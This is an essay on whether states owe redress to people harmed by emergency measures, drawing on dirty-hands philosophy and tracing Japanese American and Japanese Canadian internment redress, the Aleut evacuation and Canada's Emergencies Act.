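# Redress for wrongs committed by states in declared emergencies

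## Emergencies, moral remainder and the forms of redress

A state declares an emergency when it formally announces a crisis, such as a war, an insurrection or an epidemic, and takes powers it does not normally have. Officials then do things the law would otherwise forbid, such as detaining people without charge, seizing property, banning gatherings and shutting businesses. Redress is whatever the state does afterwards for the people it harmed, including investigations, apologies, payments and changes in the law. Some states have given substantial redress, often decades late, but many have given none.

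In July 1957 the Irish government, facing attacks by the Irish Republican Army (IRA), brought into force a power to detain suspects without trial. Within days the police arrested Gerard Lawless on suspicion of IRA activity, and the government held him for five months under this power. Suppose the suspicion was wrong and Lawless was harmless. Most people would say that the state owes him at least an admission, and probably money for the lost months. Now suppose the detention was necessary because the government could not tell in time which suspects were dangerous, and holding all of them was the only way to prevent killings. Does the state still owe a harmless detainee anything?

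### What a declaration changes in law

In domestic law, declaring an emergency usually gives the executive powers already set out in a constitution or statute, often with a time limit or a vote in parliament. In international law, a declaration makes derogation possible, which is the permitted suspension of some of the rights a state has promised by treaty to respect. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on these rights, allows derogation only in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The suspension may go no further than the situation strictly requires, it may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion, and the state must notify the other parties to the treaty. A state may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life and the prohibitions of torture and slavery, but the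 right to liberty is not among them.

The Covenant gives victims of *unlawful* detention an enforceable right to compensation, and the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar clause. If a valid derogation makes the detention lawful, the detainee has no right to compensation under either clause. Lawless took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in 1961 that his detention did not meet the Convention's ordinary guarantee of liberty, but that Ireland had validly derogated from that guarantee. The court therefore held that the question of compensation did not arise, and the same reasoning would have applied if he had been harmless.

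So the law can answer the second question with a plain no. Whether that is the right answer morally is another matter.

### Dirty hands

Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, in which an official's best available option still wrongs someone. The modern debate starts with the American political theorist Michael Walzer. In his best-known example, from *Political Action* (1973), he imagines a politician who wins office on a promise to end a colonial war and travels to the colonial capital to negotiate. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings there, set to go off within twenty-four hours, and the police have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician has always said that torture is wrong without exception, but he orders the man tortured. Walzer thinks that the politician may have done exactly the right thing in utilitarian terms (judged by the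 consequences) and is nonetheless guilty of a moral crime.

Walzer argues that moral rules "still stand" even when people override them. If rules were only guidelines that summarized what has usually worked best, an official who broke one in an exceptional case would have no reason to feel guilty and might even take some pride in it. But people who break serious moral rules tend to justify themselves, which denies fault, while also making excuses, which admits it.

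According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer later narrowed the doctrine, holding that only something like a "supreme emergency", a threat to a community's survival, could justify such acts. One of his 1973 examples had been a candidate's corrupt bargain over school-building contracts. The change matters for redress because Ireland in 1957 did not face such a threat, and neither do most states that declare emergencies, so hardly any detainees are victims of a necessary wrong under the narrower doctrine. Under the wider one, a great many may be.

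### The moral remainder

A moral remainder is what someone still owes or regrets after doing the best thing available and wronging another person by it. The idea comes mainly from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, whose 1965 paper "Ethical Consistency", as Tessman notes, largely shaped the later debate about moral dilemmas. Williams compared conflicts between moral claims with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. A person drops a belief that turns out to be false, but someone who acts on one of two conflicting desires still feels the other. De Wijze (2022), in *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?*, uses the comparison to explain why an overridden moral claim keeps some of its force, since overriding a claim does not show it to be false. A harmless detainee's claim to liberty likewise keeps some of its force when it is overridden.

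The philosopher Michael Stocker describes the same structure as double counting. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official gives a weight of 100 to the killings that a detention will prevent and a weight of 10 to the wrong done to the detainee. The official subtracts, gets 90, and signs the order. The ordinary view counts the 10 only in that sum, but Stocker counts it again on its own, against the act and the official, although it no longer bears on whether to sign.

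De Wijze finds a moral remainder only where nothing could replace or make up for the loss. If someone breaks a promise to take a child to the park because a sick person needs help, he sees regret but no remainder, since another outing can make up for it.

De Wijze (2005), in *Tragic-Remorse*, uses the term "tragic remorse" for what an official should feel after a justified act that harms someone, and distinguishes it from regret, agent-regret and ordinary remorse. Anyone, including a bystander, can regret a bad event. Agent-regret, Williams's term, is what a blameless driver feels after running over a child. Ordinary remorse includes the thought that one acted as a morally defective person. Someone who feels tragic remorse does not think this, because the act was justified, but feels stained by it and recognises the harm done to the victim.

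Critics think the idea of a moral remainder is confused. Kai Nielsen, whom de Wijze quotes, holds that an official who chooses the lesser evil does what is entirely right, and that a person can feel guilty without being guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people rightly regret many acts that are not immoral, such as punishing a child. Its example of coercion that need not be wrong is an emergency practice, the detention of people whom officials reasonably suspect of unknowingly carrying a contagious disease. If that is right, quarantine harms such people without wronging them, and there may be no moral remainder.

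A more technical version of the objection builds the exception into the right itself. It holds that people have a right to liberty only when detention would be unjustified, so a justified detention takes nothing that the detainee had a right to. Derogation works similarly in law. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, replies that this gets the order of explanation backwards, because officials are supposed to weigh a right as a reason before deciding, and this view makes it a label they attach afterwards. Eggert argues instead that an official may permissibly *infringe* a right without violating it, and that the right survives. When someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, the justification is that doing so saves the five, and the one has neither waived nor forfeited any right. The same holds for a harmless detainee, though perhaps not for one who really was planting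 bombs.

### Why a feeling is not enough

Even if the defenders of dirty hands are right, most of their discussion concerns the official. Walzer saw one difficulty with this in Max Weber's picture of the politician as a tragic hero who does terrible things and suffers for them inwardly. The problem with such a politician, Walzer writes, is that "he himself fixes the price he pays". A minister with a tender conscience suffers a great deal and one without remorse does not suffer at all, although the detainee has lost the same five months in either case. The detainee also gains nothing from the minister's suffering, and cannot measure it, check that it is sincere or take it to a court.

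Walzer wanted something more public, a definite penalty for a definite crime, but he conceded that nobody is in a position to impose it. In *Punishing "Dirty Hands"*, de Wijze (2018) tries to justify punishing such officials, against the philosopher Neil Levy's objection that punishment neither deters an act we would want repeated nor gives anyone what they deserve. Even if de Wijze succeeds, punishing the official does not restore the victim's lost wages or house, although it may show the victim that others take the wrong seriously, which is worth having.

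From the start, the remainder could also be read as a duty to provide redress. In a footnote, Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that what is left after someone breaks a rule for good reasons may be a "duty to make reparations". Finlay (2023), in *Political Violence*, likewise allows that overridden claims might regain force through the law as well as through remorse. Eggert thinks the official may have to apologise and the victim may have a claim to compensation, and Christina Nick has argued that victims have a claim to reparations. Such a duty is owed to someone, which the American philosopher Margaret Urban Walker thinks is most of the point. Her *Moral Vulnerability and the Task of Reparations* (2014) argues that reparations exist above all to confirm that victims have the standing to call others to account, and that a victim whose demand goes unanswered suffers a second injury.

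In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered officers to threaten a kidnapper, Magnus Gäfgen, with torture to find an eleven-year-old boy. Eggert and de Wijze both use the case as an example of dirty hands. German courts later found Daschner guilty and awarded Gäfgen 3,000 euros. Gäfgen had an enforceable claim because the courts refused to treat the threat as justified, whereas Lawless, whose detention the law did treat as justified, received nothing.

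### The forms of redress

In December 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted its Basic Principles on remedy and reparation for victims of gross violations of human rights. As Walker summarises them, they recognise five forms of reparation. For someone detained under an emergency order they might look like this:

- Restitution: the state releases the detainee and gives back the house it seized.
- Compensation: it pays for the wages lost during the detention.
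- Rehabilitation: it provides treatment for an illness that began in the camp.
- Satisfaction: it publishes the truth about the detention and makes an official apology, a statement in which its authorised representative names the wrong, accepts responsibility and expresses remorse.
- Guarantees of non-repetition: it changes the law so that a judge must review every future detention within days.

One form of redress cannot always replace another. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux just compensation for taking the Black Hills, but the Sioux wanted the land. By the time Walker wrote, they had left more than $500 million untouched in trust. Japan's Asian Women's Fund offered money to women whom the Japanese army had forced into sexual slavery. Many refused it, partly because much of the money came from private donors and partly because they believed no apology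 had unreservedly accepted the government's blame.

The Basic Principles, however, fit a necessary detention badly, because they presuppose a violation and a state that has validly derogated will reply that it committed none. A guarantee of non-repetition makes little sense for an act that the state ought to repeat if the same danger returned. Apology is also awkward, because Walker quotes Bernard Boxill's view that a wrongdoer who makes amends must acknowledge a prior "error", and a government that chose the best available option made no error, or at least not one of the usual sort. It would have to say that it wronged the detainee and would do so again, which is coherent if Walzer is right but is not what anyone expects from an apology. Restitution, compensation and rehabilitation avoid this difficulty, because a state can return a house or pay lost wages without first deciding whether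 it acted badly.

### Abuse, mistake and justified wrong

Much therefore depends on the kind of case. An abuse is the use of emergency powers when the emergency does not call for them, out of prejudice or to silence opponents, or with pointless cruelty. In an honest mistake, officials act in good faith on reasonable evidence that turns out to be misleading. A justified wrong is an act that was the best available but still wronged someone. Walzer distinguished these cases. He limited the problem of dirty hands to crimes that "ought to be committed", which excludes wanton cruelty, and he recognised that a conscientious official may still make mistakes.

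In practice, it can be hard to tell a mistake from a justified wrong. Suppose a government detains a hundred suspects, knowing that about thirty of them are harmless but not which ones. To each of the thirty, the detention will look like a mistake. But the government foresaw that it would detain harmless people and accepted this, so if the policy was the best available, those thirty suffered a justified wrong. It would be a little dishonest to tell them later that there had been an error in their file.

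Governments also have an interest in describing their wrongs as justified. An official who has abused a power will plead necessity, and de Wijze concedes that the idea of justified wrongdoing can be used to excuse acts that were never justified. The best-known redress, for the internment of Japanese Americans, followed an official finding that racism, war hysteria and failed leadership had caused it, which amounts to a finding of abuse. It is much less clear what a government would do for people it had harmed if it still believed, perhaps correctly, that the harm was justified.

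Nozick's duty to make reparations leaves open who must pay, how much, and on what proof. A state could settle those points before an emergency by committing to a rule for what it will owe people harmed by its emergency measures, whether or not those measures are justified. The rule could cover detention, quarantine, and powers that governments may want in the future, such as ordering the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. The question is whether promising redress beforehand can turn the moral remainder into a definite duty that a detainee who posed no threat could enforce against a government convinced it had no choice.

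## Redress for Japanese American internment in the United States

The United States had made no promise of redress when it entered the Second World War. The Japanese Americans it detained had to win redress afterwards from a government that had told the courts the detention was necessary. After the war, they received some money for lost property. More than forty years later, the government gave an apology and $20,000 each to those who were still alive, and only to them.

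### Removal and detention

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and Congress declared war the next day. On 19 February 1942 President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which allowed Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his chosen commanders to exclude anyone from designated military areas. The order did not mention Japanese Americans, but Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who was responsible for West Coast security, had already recommended removing them, and he used the order to remove them. In March Congress made it a crime to violate restrictions imposed under the order.

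The fullest official account is *Personal Justice Denied* (1982), by the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress set up in 1980. The government first urged Japanese American families to move inland on their own. When that failed, the army took about 120,000 people to racetracks and fairgrounds, and then to barrack camps behind barbed wire, without reviewing individual cases. Most were US citizens, and most of the others were immigrants whom the law barred from citizenship. Some families had six or eight days to dispose of their property, and they could bring only what they could carry. In the camps, a family of any size lived in a single room of at most 20 by 24 feet, and unskilled workers earned $12 a month.

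### The wartime rulings

In 1943 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions of Gordon Hirabayashi, a student, and Minoru Yasui, a lawyer, for breaking a curfew that DeWitt had imposed on people of Japanese ancestry. On 18 December 1944 it voted six to three to uphold Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in an area from which DeWitt had excluded him. The majority accepted the army's claim that it could not quickly separate the disloyal from the loyal. Justice Robert Jackson dissented. He argued that the ruling was more dangerous than the order because a military order ends with the emergency, while a principle that a court has approved "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official who can plausibly claim an urgent need.

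On the same day, the court held that the government could not go on detaining Mitsuye Endo, whose loyalty it admitted. The court ruled on the narrow ground that Congress had never authorised the detention of loyal citizens, so it did not have to decide whether the Constitution would have allowed it. The army announced the end of the exclusion the day before the ruling, and people began going home in January 1945. None of the four cases gave anyone a right to compensation. The position was much like Lawless's in Ireland, because people have little to sue over once a court accepts that the state's actions were necessary.

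### The 1948 claims law

Congress first attempted compensation in 1948 with the Japanese-American Evacuation Claims Act, which covered property damaged or lost as a "reasonable and natural consequence" of the removal. It paid nothing for lost liberty, lost earnings, illness or death in the camps, or the stigma of suspected disloyalty, because Congress thought such claims too speculative.

People filed 26,568 claims for a total of $148 million, and the government paid about $37 million, a quarter of that. The commission later attributed much of the shortfall to the claims procedure. Claimants had to prove their losses, but few had taken their account books to the camps, and the tax authorities had already destroyed most of their returns for 1939 to 1942. The Attorney General had to rule on each claim separately and decided only 232 in 1949 and 1950. Officials published rulings on tiny sums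 as precedents. They refused $7.50 for Japanese phonograph records that a frightened owner had destroyed, reasoning that general hysteria rather than the removal had caused the loss. They allowed $3 for an advertisement to sell a car after a thorough review.

In 1951 Congress sped up the claims process by letting officials settle any claim for up to $2,500 or 75 per cent of its value, whichever was less. Someone who claimed $10,000 could therefore get at most $2,500. Most claimants had little money and took what they could get quickly, and by the end of 1955 the government had settled about 22,000 claims. Larger claims took longer, and according to the National Archives' *Japanese American Internment*, officials decided the last one in 1965.

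How much people lost is uncertain. When the commission asked, the Federal Reserve could find no basis for the $400 million estimate that writers often attribute to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Leonard Broom and Ruth Riemer, who studied Los Angeles soon after the war, estimated that the median adult lost $1,000 in property and $2,500 in income. From their estimates, which it considered conservative, the commission calculated that payments under the 1948 law should have totaled about $77 million, roughly twice the actual amount.

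### The commission and military necessity

By the 1970s Japanese American groups were campaigning for redress but disagreed about how to get it. Congressman Mike Lowry introduced a bill in 1979 that would have paid each internee $15,000 plus $15 for every day of internment, but it did not pass. Congress instead created the commission to review the facts and recommend remedies.

The commission had nine members, including former Supreme Court justice Arthur Goldberg and serving Republican congressman Daniel Lungren. It held 20 days of hearings between July and December 1981 and heard more than 750 witnesses, most of them former internees. The staff relied mainly on memoranda and transcripts from the time to establish how decisions were made inside the government, because forty-year-old memories can be unreliable. They used testimony mostly to describe life in the camps.

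The government had justified the removal as a military necessity, so the commission examined each of DeWitt's stated reasons. He had cited reports of signals from the shore to enemy submarines, but the Federal Communications Commission had investigated these and confirmed none. He had also cited weapons and contraband that the FBI found in Japanese homes. Most of it was ordinary household property, and the FBI had concluded that the searches turned up no dangerous person it could not have found otherwise. Other reasons, such as Japanese-language schools and Shinto worship, were lawful activities. In February 1942 DeWitt had also treated the absence of sabotage so far as a sign that people of Japanese descent were organised and waiting.

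The comparison with Hawaii is probably the strongest evidence that the danger used to justify internment was not real. Japan had attacked Hawaii, and nearly 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived there, more than a third of the population, so any danger should have been greatest there. But the army took fewer than 2,000 of them into custody during the war. The commanding general, Delos Emmons, resisted pressure for mass removal, partly because the islands needed the labour.

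The way the government carried out the policy on the mainland was also hard to reconcile with its rationale. In the first weeks, the army let people it considered potential saboteurs move freely to inland states that had dams, power lines and war factories. By the spring of 1943, Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, had concluded that nothing justified excluding loyal citizens from the coast. The exclusion continued for at least another eighteen months, and Roosevelt agreed to end it only at the first cabinet meeting after the November 1944 election. Even if the original order was defensible in the panic of early 1942, the delay still needs explaining, and the commission found no explanation except politics.

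The commission relied largely on what officials knew at the time rather than on hindsight. Naval intelligence officers and the FBI had advised that watching suspicious individuals, or reviewing them one by one, would be enough, and the Army General Staff had ruled out a sustained Japanese attack on the coast. DeWitt seems to have sincerely believed that ethnicity determined loyalty, but he had no reasonable evidence for this, so it was not an honest mistake. John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, and Karl Bendetsen, an army officer who had helped plan the removal, continued to defend it, and some witnesses told the commission that nobody could recreate the atmosphere of 1942. The commission concluded unanimously that the causes were "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

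The commission published its recommendations separately, in June 1983. In *Statement of Joan Z. Bernstein*, its chair summarised the main ones for Congress as an apology, pardons, an educational fund, and $1.5 billion to pay $20,000 to each survivor. Lungren had joined the findings but dissented from the financial recommendations.

### The reopened convictions

While the commission was working, the legal scholar Peter Irons and one of the commission's researchers, Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, found wartime files showing that officials had misled the Supreme Court. DeWitt wrote in his original report that everyone had to be removed because no amount of time would make it possible to tell who was loyal. This contradicted the government's argument in court that there had been too little time to find out, so the War Department had the passage rewritten and the first version burned, but one copy survived.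 Justice Department lawyers had also known that the signalling reports were false, and their superiors had weakened a footnote they wrote to warn the court.

Korematsu, Hirabayashi and Yasui then sought writs of *coram nobis*, which allow a court to correct an old conviction that rests on a fundamental error. In 1983 a federal judge in San Francisco took account of the commission's findings and vacated Korematsu's conviction. A court of appeals cleared Hirabayashi completely in 1987. Yasui's judge vacated his conviction but declined to rule on whether the government had acted improperly, and Yasui died while appealing for that ruling. These courts could not overrule the Supreme Court, so its 1944 decision against Korematsu remained a precedent.

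William Hohri and other former internees filed a class action for damages in 1983, but after several appeals the courts dismissed it because it came too late. By 1988, former internees had an official finding that the government had wronged them and proof that it had deceived the courts, but they had no claim to money that a judge would enforce, so they depended on Congress for compensation.

### What the Civil Liberties Act promised

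President Ronald Reagan signed the Civil Liberties Act on 10 August 1988, and a similar Canadian agreement followed within weeks. The American statute is the first title of *Public Law 100-383* (1988), which opens with a finding taken almost word for word from the commission. The finding is that officials acted "without adequate security reasons", and it repeats the three causes. At the end of the same passage, Congress apologizes "on behalf of the Nation" for violations of basic civil liberties and constitutional rights. Congress accepts responsibility and does not claim that the internment was necessary.

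The next two sections are weaker. Section 102 only requests that the Attorney General review convictions for resisting the removal and recommend pardons. Section 103 directs agencies to consider generously applications from people who lost a government job or benefit, but gives the agencies no new power to restore what was lost.

Section 104 creates a fund and authorises $1.25 billion for it, with no more than $500 million in any year. Section 105 pays each eligible person $20,000. The amount is the same for someone who spent a few months in a camp and someone who spent three years there, and for a farm owner and a child. This made the scheme cheap to run and spared elderly people from having to prove their losses again, but the payment was not based on what each person had lost. By the consumer price index, $20,000 in 1990 bought about as much as $2,500 had in 1942. That is less than Broom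 and Riemer's estimate of the property and income the median adult had lost, even without interest or compensation for the detention itself. For tax purposes, the Act treats the payment as damages for human suffering.

Accepting the money settled all claims against the United States arising from the internment. Anyone who did not respond within 18 months of being notified counted as having accepted. Hohri's suit was about to fail, so most people gave up little of practical value, though nobody could be sure of that when Congress drafted the clause.

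Section 106 set up a board to spend part of the fund on research and public education, so that people would remember the internment and understand its causes. In 1997 the board helped republish the commission's report.

Section 108 limits eligibility to people of Japanese ancestry who had been citizens or permanent residents, had lost liberty or property because of that ancestry, and were alive on 10 August 1988. The family of an internee who died before that date received nothing, but if an eligible internee died after it, the $20,000 went to the surviving spouse or, if there was none, to the children or the parents. Roughly half of the internees were already dead by Congress's estimate, including most of the immigrant generation, who had lost the farms and shops. Paying only survivors has some merit, because an apology is better made to the person wronged than to a grandchild. But the rule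 also means that a government pays less if it delays, and the United States had delayed for 43 years after the camps began to empty.

### The Aleuts

The second title of the same law covers the Aleuts, a smaller group whose evacuation is closer to a justified wrong than anything else in the case. In June and July 1942, as Japanese forces attacked Alaska's Aleutian Islands, the US military evacuated 876 Aleuts from their villages. The commission thought the evacuation was sound policy because the islands were a battlefield and Japanese troops captured the 42 Aleuts who were still on Attu.

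Officials housed the evacuated Aleuts in disused canneries and a gold mine in south-eastern Alaska. In the cannery at Funter Bay, nine-tenths of the people shared one toilet on the beach, and some slept in shifts. About one in ten died during the two or three years away, and the survivors returned to houses that American troops had looted. Japan no longer held any of the Aleutian Islands by August 1943, but most of the Aleuts from outside the Pribilof Islands could not return until 1945.

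Congress gave each surviving Aleut evacuee $12,000, with up to $5 million more for the villages and $1.4 million for damaged churches. It also authorised up to $15 million for the land on Attu, which it did not return, except possibly for a small site around the old village. The law describes failures of care and protection, but it contains no apology to the Aleuts like the one to Japanese Americans.

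Congress's stated reasons for paying the Aleut evacuees all concern neglect, looting and delay, none of which was necessary to the evacuation. Those reasons do not make the payments a precedent for compensating people harmed by a justified emergency measure. But the eligibility rule was broader than the reasons, because every surviving evacuee could receive $12,000 without showing illness or loss. Congress therefore did pay people simply for having gone through a justified evacuation, even though it did not say that it owed them for that.

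### From authorisation to payment

The 1988 law authorised payments but did not fund them. In the US budget system, an *authorisation* permits spending up to some limit, and a separate *appropriation* supplies the money. Section 109 made the payments subject to appropriations, so they depended on each year's budget. The budget for the following year allotted $20 million, enough for 1,000 people. At that rate, paying all of the estimated 65,000 survivors would have taken 65 years.

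Campaigners went back to writing letters and protesting. The National Coalition for Redress/Reparations (NCRR), in *Working with the Office of Redress Administration (ORA), 1988 to 1998*, recalls the community's anger as older people died each month. In November 1989 Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, a veteran of the Japanese American combat regiment, secured a law that turned the payments into an entitlement. Its text, reproduced in a note in the U.S. Code, appropriates the maximum authorised amount "for each fiscal year beginning on or after October 1, 1990", so campaigners no longer had to win a new vote every year. A later Congress could still have repealed the law, but it could no longer withhold the promised money simply by failing to act.

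The Justice Department had meanwhile set up an Office of Redress Administration. The Act required the office to find eligible people from government records without waiting for them to apply. This relieved claimants of the burden that had done so much harm under the 1948 law. *Office of Redress Administration*, in the Densho Encyclopedia, a reference work on the internment, describes staff entering camp records into a database and recovering data from a magnetic tape of old punch cards. In *Redress for Japanese Americans Under the Civil Liberties Act of 1988*, a guide for members of Congress, Sayler (1990) explains that the office relied on the final roster of each camp, and on change-of-residence cards for people who had left the coast before the army could remove them. Where no document survived, the office sometimes accepted sworn statements from witnesses.

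Officials could establish from the records who had been in a camp, but half a century later they still had to find these people, many of whom distrusted the government. The office's first director, Robert Bratt, spent much of his first year travelling to the West Coast to meet community groups. The office also held workshops and ran a telephone line in English and Japanese.

The Office of Redress Administration paid the oldest survivors first. On 9 October 1990 the Attorney General handed cheques to nine people in Washington, the eldest of them Mamoru Eto, a minister aged 107. More than 20,000 people received payment that month. Far more survivors came forward than expected, and Congress had to raise the spending limit in 1992. By the time the office closed in February 1999, it had paid 82,219 people a total of more than $1.6 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Ten Year Program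 to Compensate Japanese Americans Interned During World War II* (1999). The department thought it had accounted for almost 99 per cent of those eligible.

### People the Act left out

Officials at first rejected claims from more than 2,000 people. Many were children of families who had moved inland in March 1942 to escape the army. Linda Consolo was born in Utah after her parents left the coast, so she had never been in a camp, but the exclusion order had kept her from living where her family came from. She and another claimant, Douglas Ishida, sued and won, and according to NCRR their cases helped about 900 others. Officials still refused children in this group born after 20 January 1945, reasoning that their parents could have returned by then.

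The Act covered only people of Japanese ancestry and, later, some others such as spouses, though the government had also interned thousands of German and Italian nationals. Arthur Jacobs, an American-born man who had gone into a camp as a boy with his German father, argued in court that excluding him was discriminatory. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 1992, partly because German internees had had individual hearings and Japanese Americans had not. On this view, redress was for racial injustice, so a harmless child detained for another reason got nothing, however long the detention lasted.

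The exclusion of Japanese Latin Americans was the hardest to defend. During the war the United States arranged with several Latin American governments to take about 2,300 people of Japanese ancestry, four-fifths of them from Peru, and held them in American camps. It wanted to exchange some of them for Americans held by Japan. American officials brought them in under guard and then, as Sayler notes, classified them as illegal aliens. This classification counted against them in 1988, because the Act paid only those who had been citizens or permanent residents when they were interned. Some had later obtained permanent residence backdated to their arrival, and 189 of these received the full $20,000. Others, who might have lived in the same barracks, had become residents by a different legal route and received nothing.

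Carmen Mochizuki and other former internees sued in 1996. The judge was sympathetic but not ready to rule in their favour, and in 1998 the government offered to settle for a letter of apology and $5,000 each, a quarter of the standard payment, as long as money remained in the fund. The fund ran out after the Department of Justice had paid 145 people, and Congress had to vote more money in 1999 to pay almost 400 others whose claims had been approved. Art Shibayama, one of a few who refused the settlement, took his case with his brothers to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. In 2020, two years after his death, the Commission found that the United States had violated the brothers' rights and recommended reparation. Its recommendations do not bind American courts.

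### What redress meant to recipients

President George H. W. Bush admitted in a letter sent with each cheque that "we can never fully right the wrongs of the past". At the Los Angeles ceremony, Teru Noda, who was over a hundred, told the Los Angeles Times that the payment was "something I never expected". Remarks made at a ceremony are weak evidence of how the 82,000 recipients felt.

The small number of refusals is a somewhat better indication. The Densho Encyclopedia counts thirty people who turned the payment down. The American payment came from public funds and followed a plain admission of blame, unlike the money from Japan's Asian Women's Fund, which many women refused. But many recipients were old and could use $20,000, so accepting it does not show that they thought the matter was settled.

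In a survey published in 2002, the psychologist Donna Nagata and her colleague Yuzuru Takeshita questioned former internees of the Nisei generation, the American-born children of Japanese immigrants. Respondents thought redress had done more to restore their faith in the government than to relieve the suffering the internment had caused. This result seems believable and fits Walker's view of what reparations are for. But the survey could not include internees who died before 1988, and most of the Nisei had been young in the camps. Their parents, who had lost the most, might have answered differently.

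### Whether the Act prevented repetition

One of the Act's stated purposes was to discourage similar injustices. Its only real means of doing so was the education fund, because nothing in the Act limits what a president may do in a future emergency. Congress had passed a stronger guarantee against repetition in 1971, after a campaign in which many Japanese Americans took part. That law repealed a Cold War statute that had allowed emergency detention, and it prohibited the government from detaining any citizen except under an act of Congress. It protects only citizens, and Congress can remove the protection by passing another statute, as it probably would have done in the mood of March 1942.

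The *Korematsu* decision stood until 2018, when Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Hawaii* that it "was gravely wrong the day it was decided". The same opinion upheld, by five votes to four, President Donald Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and it deferred to the president's judgement about national security. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority was repeating the old error while disowning it. Roberts replied that an order moving citizens to camps because of their race had nothing to do with a rule about which foreigners may enter. The measures do differ a great deal, but Jackson thought *Korematsu* was dangerous because judges had accepted a claim of urgent need without examining it. The 2018 ruling did not settle how closely judges must examine such claims in future.

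In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which Roosevelt had used in December 1941 to arrest Japanese, German and Italian nationals. The statute allows a president to detain and deport citizens of a hostile nation during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". The United States was not at war with Venezuela, but Trump declared that a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, was invading the country in concert with the Venezuelan government. Officials flew more than 130 men to a prison in El Salvador without a hearing. Relatives and lawyers of many of the men said the men did not belong to the gang.

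The courts behaved differently from those of the 1940s. Within weeks the Supreme Court held that the government must give people notice and a chance to challenge their removal, a chance that internees in 1942 did not have. In May 2025 it held that about a day's notice was not enough. Both rulings came too late to protect the men already in El Salvador. In September a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the gang's activities were not an invasion, but the full court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, and heard arguments in January 2026.

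Congress's 1988 apology covered only US citizens and permanent residents. It left out the Peruvian men whom the United States had brought to the camps and called illegal, because most, if not all, of them were neither.

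## Canada's legal duty to compensate for emergency measures

Canada also removed and interned people of Japanese ancestry during the Second World War. It apologised and paid the survivors in September 1988, six weeks after the United States passed its own redress law. In July 1988, the Canadian Parliament had already passed the Emergencies Act, which requires the government to compensate people who suffer loss through an emergency measure, whether or not the measure was justified. This is an advance commitment, a promise of redress made before the emergency, and the American law did not include one. Canada has declared one emergency under the Act, in 2022.

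### The War Measures Act

The Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act of August 1914. As Niemczak and Rosen (2001) explain in *Emergencies Act*, a background paper for members of Parliament, the old law let the cabinet proclaim a war, invasion or insurrection, "real or apprehended", and the proclamation was conclusive evidence that one existed. The cabinet could then make whatever orders it thought necessary for security, which left a court very little to review. The War Measures Act provided for compensation only where the government appropriated property, and a disputed claim reached a court only if the minister of justice referred it.

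In February 1942 the cabinet used these powers to order everyone of Japanese ancestry out of a strip 100 miles wide along the coast of British Columbia. The order affected about 22,000 people, most of them citizens. Senior army and police officers saw no military need for it. Many families first slept in livestock buildings at Vancouver's exhibition ground. Officials then sent people to old mining towns in the interior, to road camps or to sugar-beet farms.

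A government official called the Custodian of Enemy Property took charge of Japanese Canadians' houses, farms and shops, supposedly to look after them. In January 1943 the cabinet let the Custodian sell this property without the owners' consent, and the government took the owners' living costs in the camps out of the proceeds. Many American internees, by contrast, had sold their own property in a hurry at terrible prices. Canada kept Japanese Canadians off the coast until April 1949, more than four years after people began returning to California. In 1946 it shipped nearly 4,000 of them to Japan, including many who had been born in Canada.

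Three owners challenged the sales in court. In 1947 the Exchequer Court, which heard claims against the federal government, rejected their case, holding that the Custodian was not a servant of the Crown (the state as a legal person). A commission led by Justice Henry Bird later paid about $1.2 million to owners whose property had sold for less than it was worth. The commission, like the American claims law of 1948, provided no compensation for the detention.

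### October 1970

The government used the War Measures Act in peacetime only once. In October 1970, the Front de libération du Québec (FLQ), a violent separatist group, kidnapped a British diplomat, James Cross, and a Quebec minister, Pierre Laporte. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government invoked the Act on 16 October by proclaiming an apprehended insurrection, and the FLQ killed Laporte the next day. Police arrested 497 people without warrants and released 435 without charge.

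The kidnappings were real, so these 435 people are closer than the Japanese Canadians to the case of a harmless person detained because the government cannot tell in time who is dangerous. But police also arrested poets, singers and union activists with no known link to the kidnappings, and it is hard to believe that all of those arrests were good-faith guesses. Quebec's ombudsman heard complaints afterwards, and the provincial government agreed to compensate people whom police had arrested unjustly, although the War Measures Act did not require it to.

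### The agreement of September 1988

Pierre Trudeau refused to compensate Japanese Canadians, arguing that a government's task was to be just in its own time. Prime Minister Brian Mulroney settled with the National Association of Japanese Canadians on 22 September 1988. The Canadian Encyclopedia's article *Emergencies Act* notes that he also apologised in the House of Commons. Each survivor received C$21,000. The government also gave C$12 million to the Japanese Canadian community and C$24 million for a foundation against racism. It offered citizenship to those it had sent to Japan and pardons to people convicted under the wartime orders, whereas the American law had only asked the Attorney General to review convictions.

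As in the United States, the payments were equal for everyone, and the families of people who had already died got nothing. In 1986, accountants hired by the association had estimated the community's economic losses at $443 million in that year's dollars. Nearly 18,000 people received the $21,000, or about $380 million in total, so the individual payments did not cover even the economic losses, let alone compensate for the detention. People interned in the First World War waited longer. The Canadian Encyclopedia records that the government set up a fund for commemoration and education in 2008, when hardly any of them can have been alive.

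### What the Emergencies Act changed

The Emergencies Act received royal assent on 21 July 1988, so the September agreement cannot have caused it. The internment and the arrests of 1970 contributed to both. The Canadian Encyclopedia traces the reform to lobbying by former internees and to Trudeau's unkept promise after 1970 to limit the War Measures Act.

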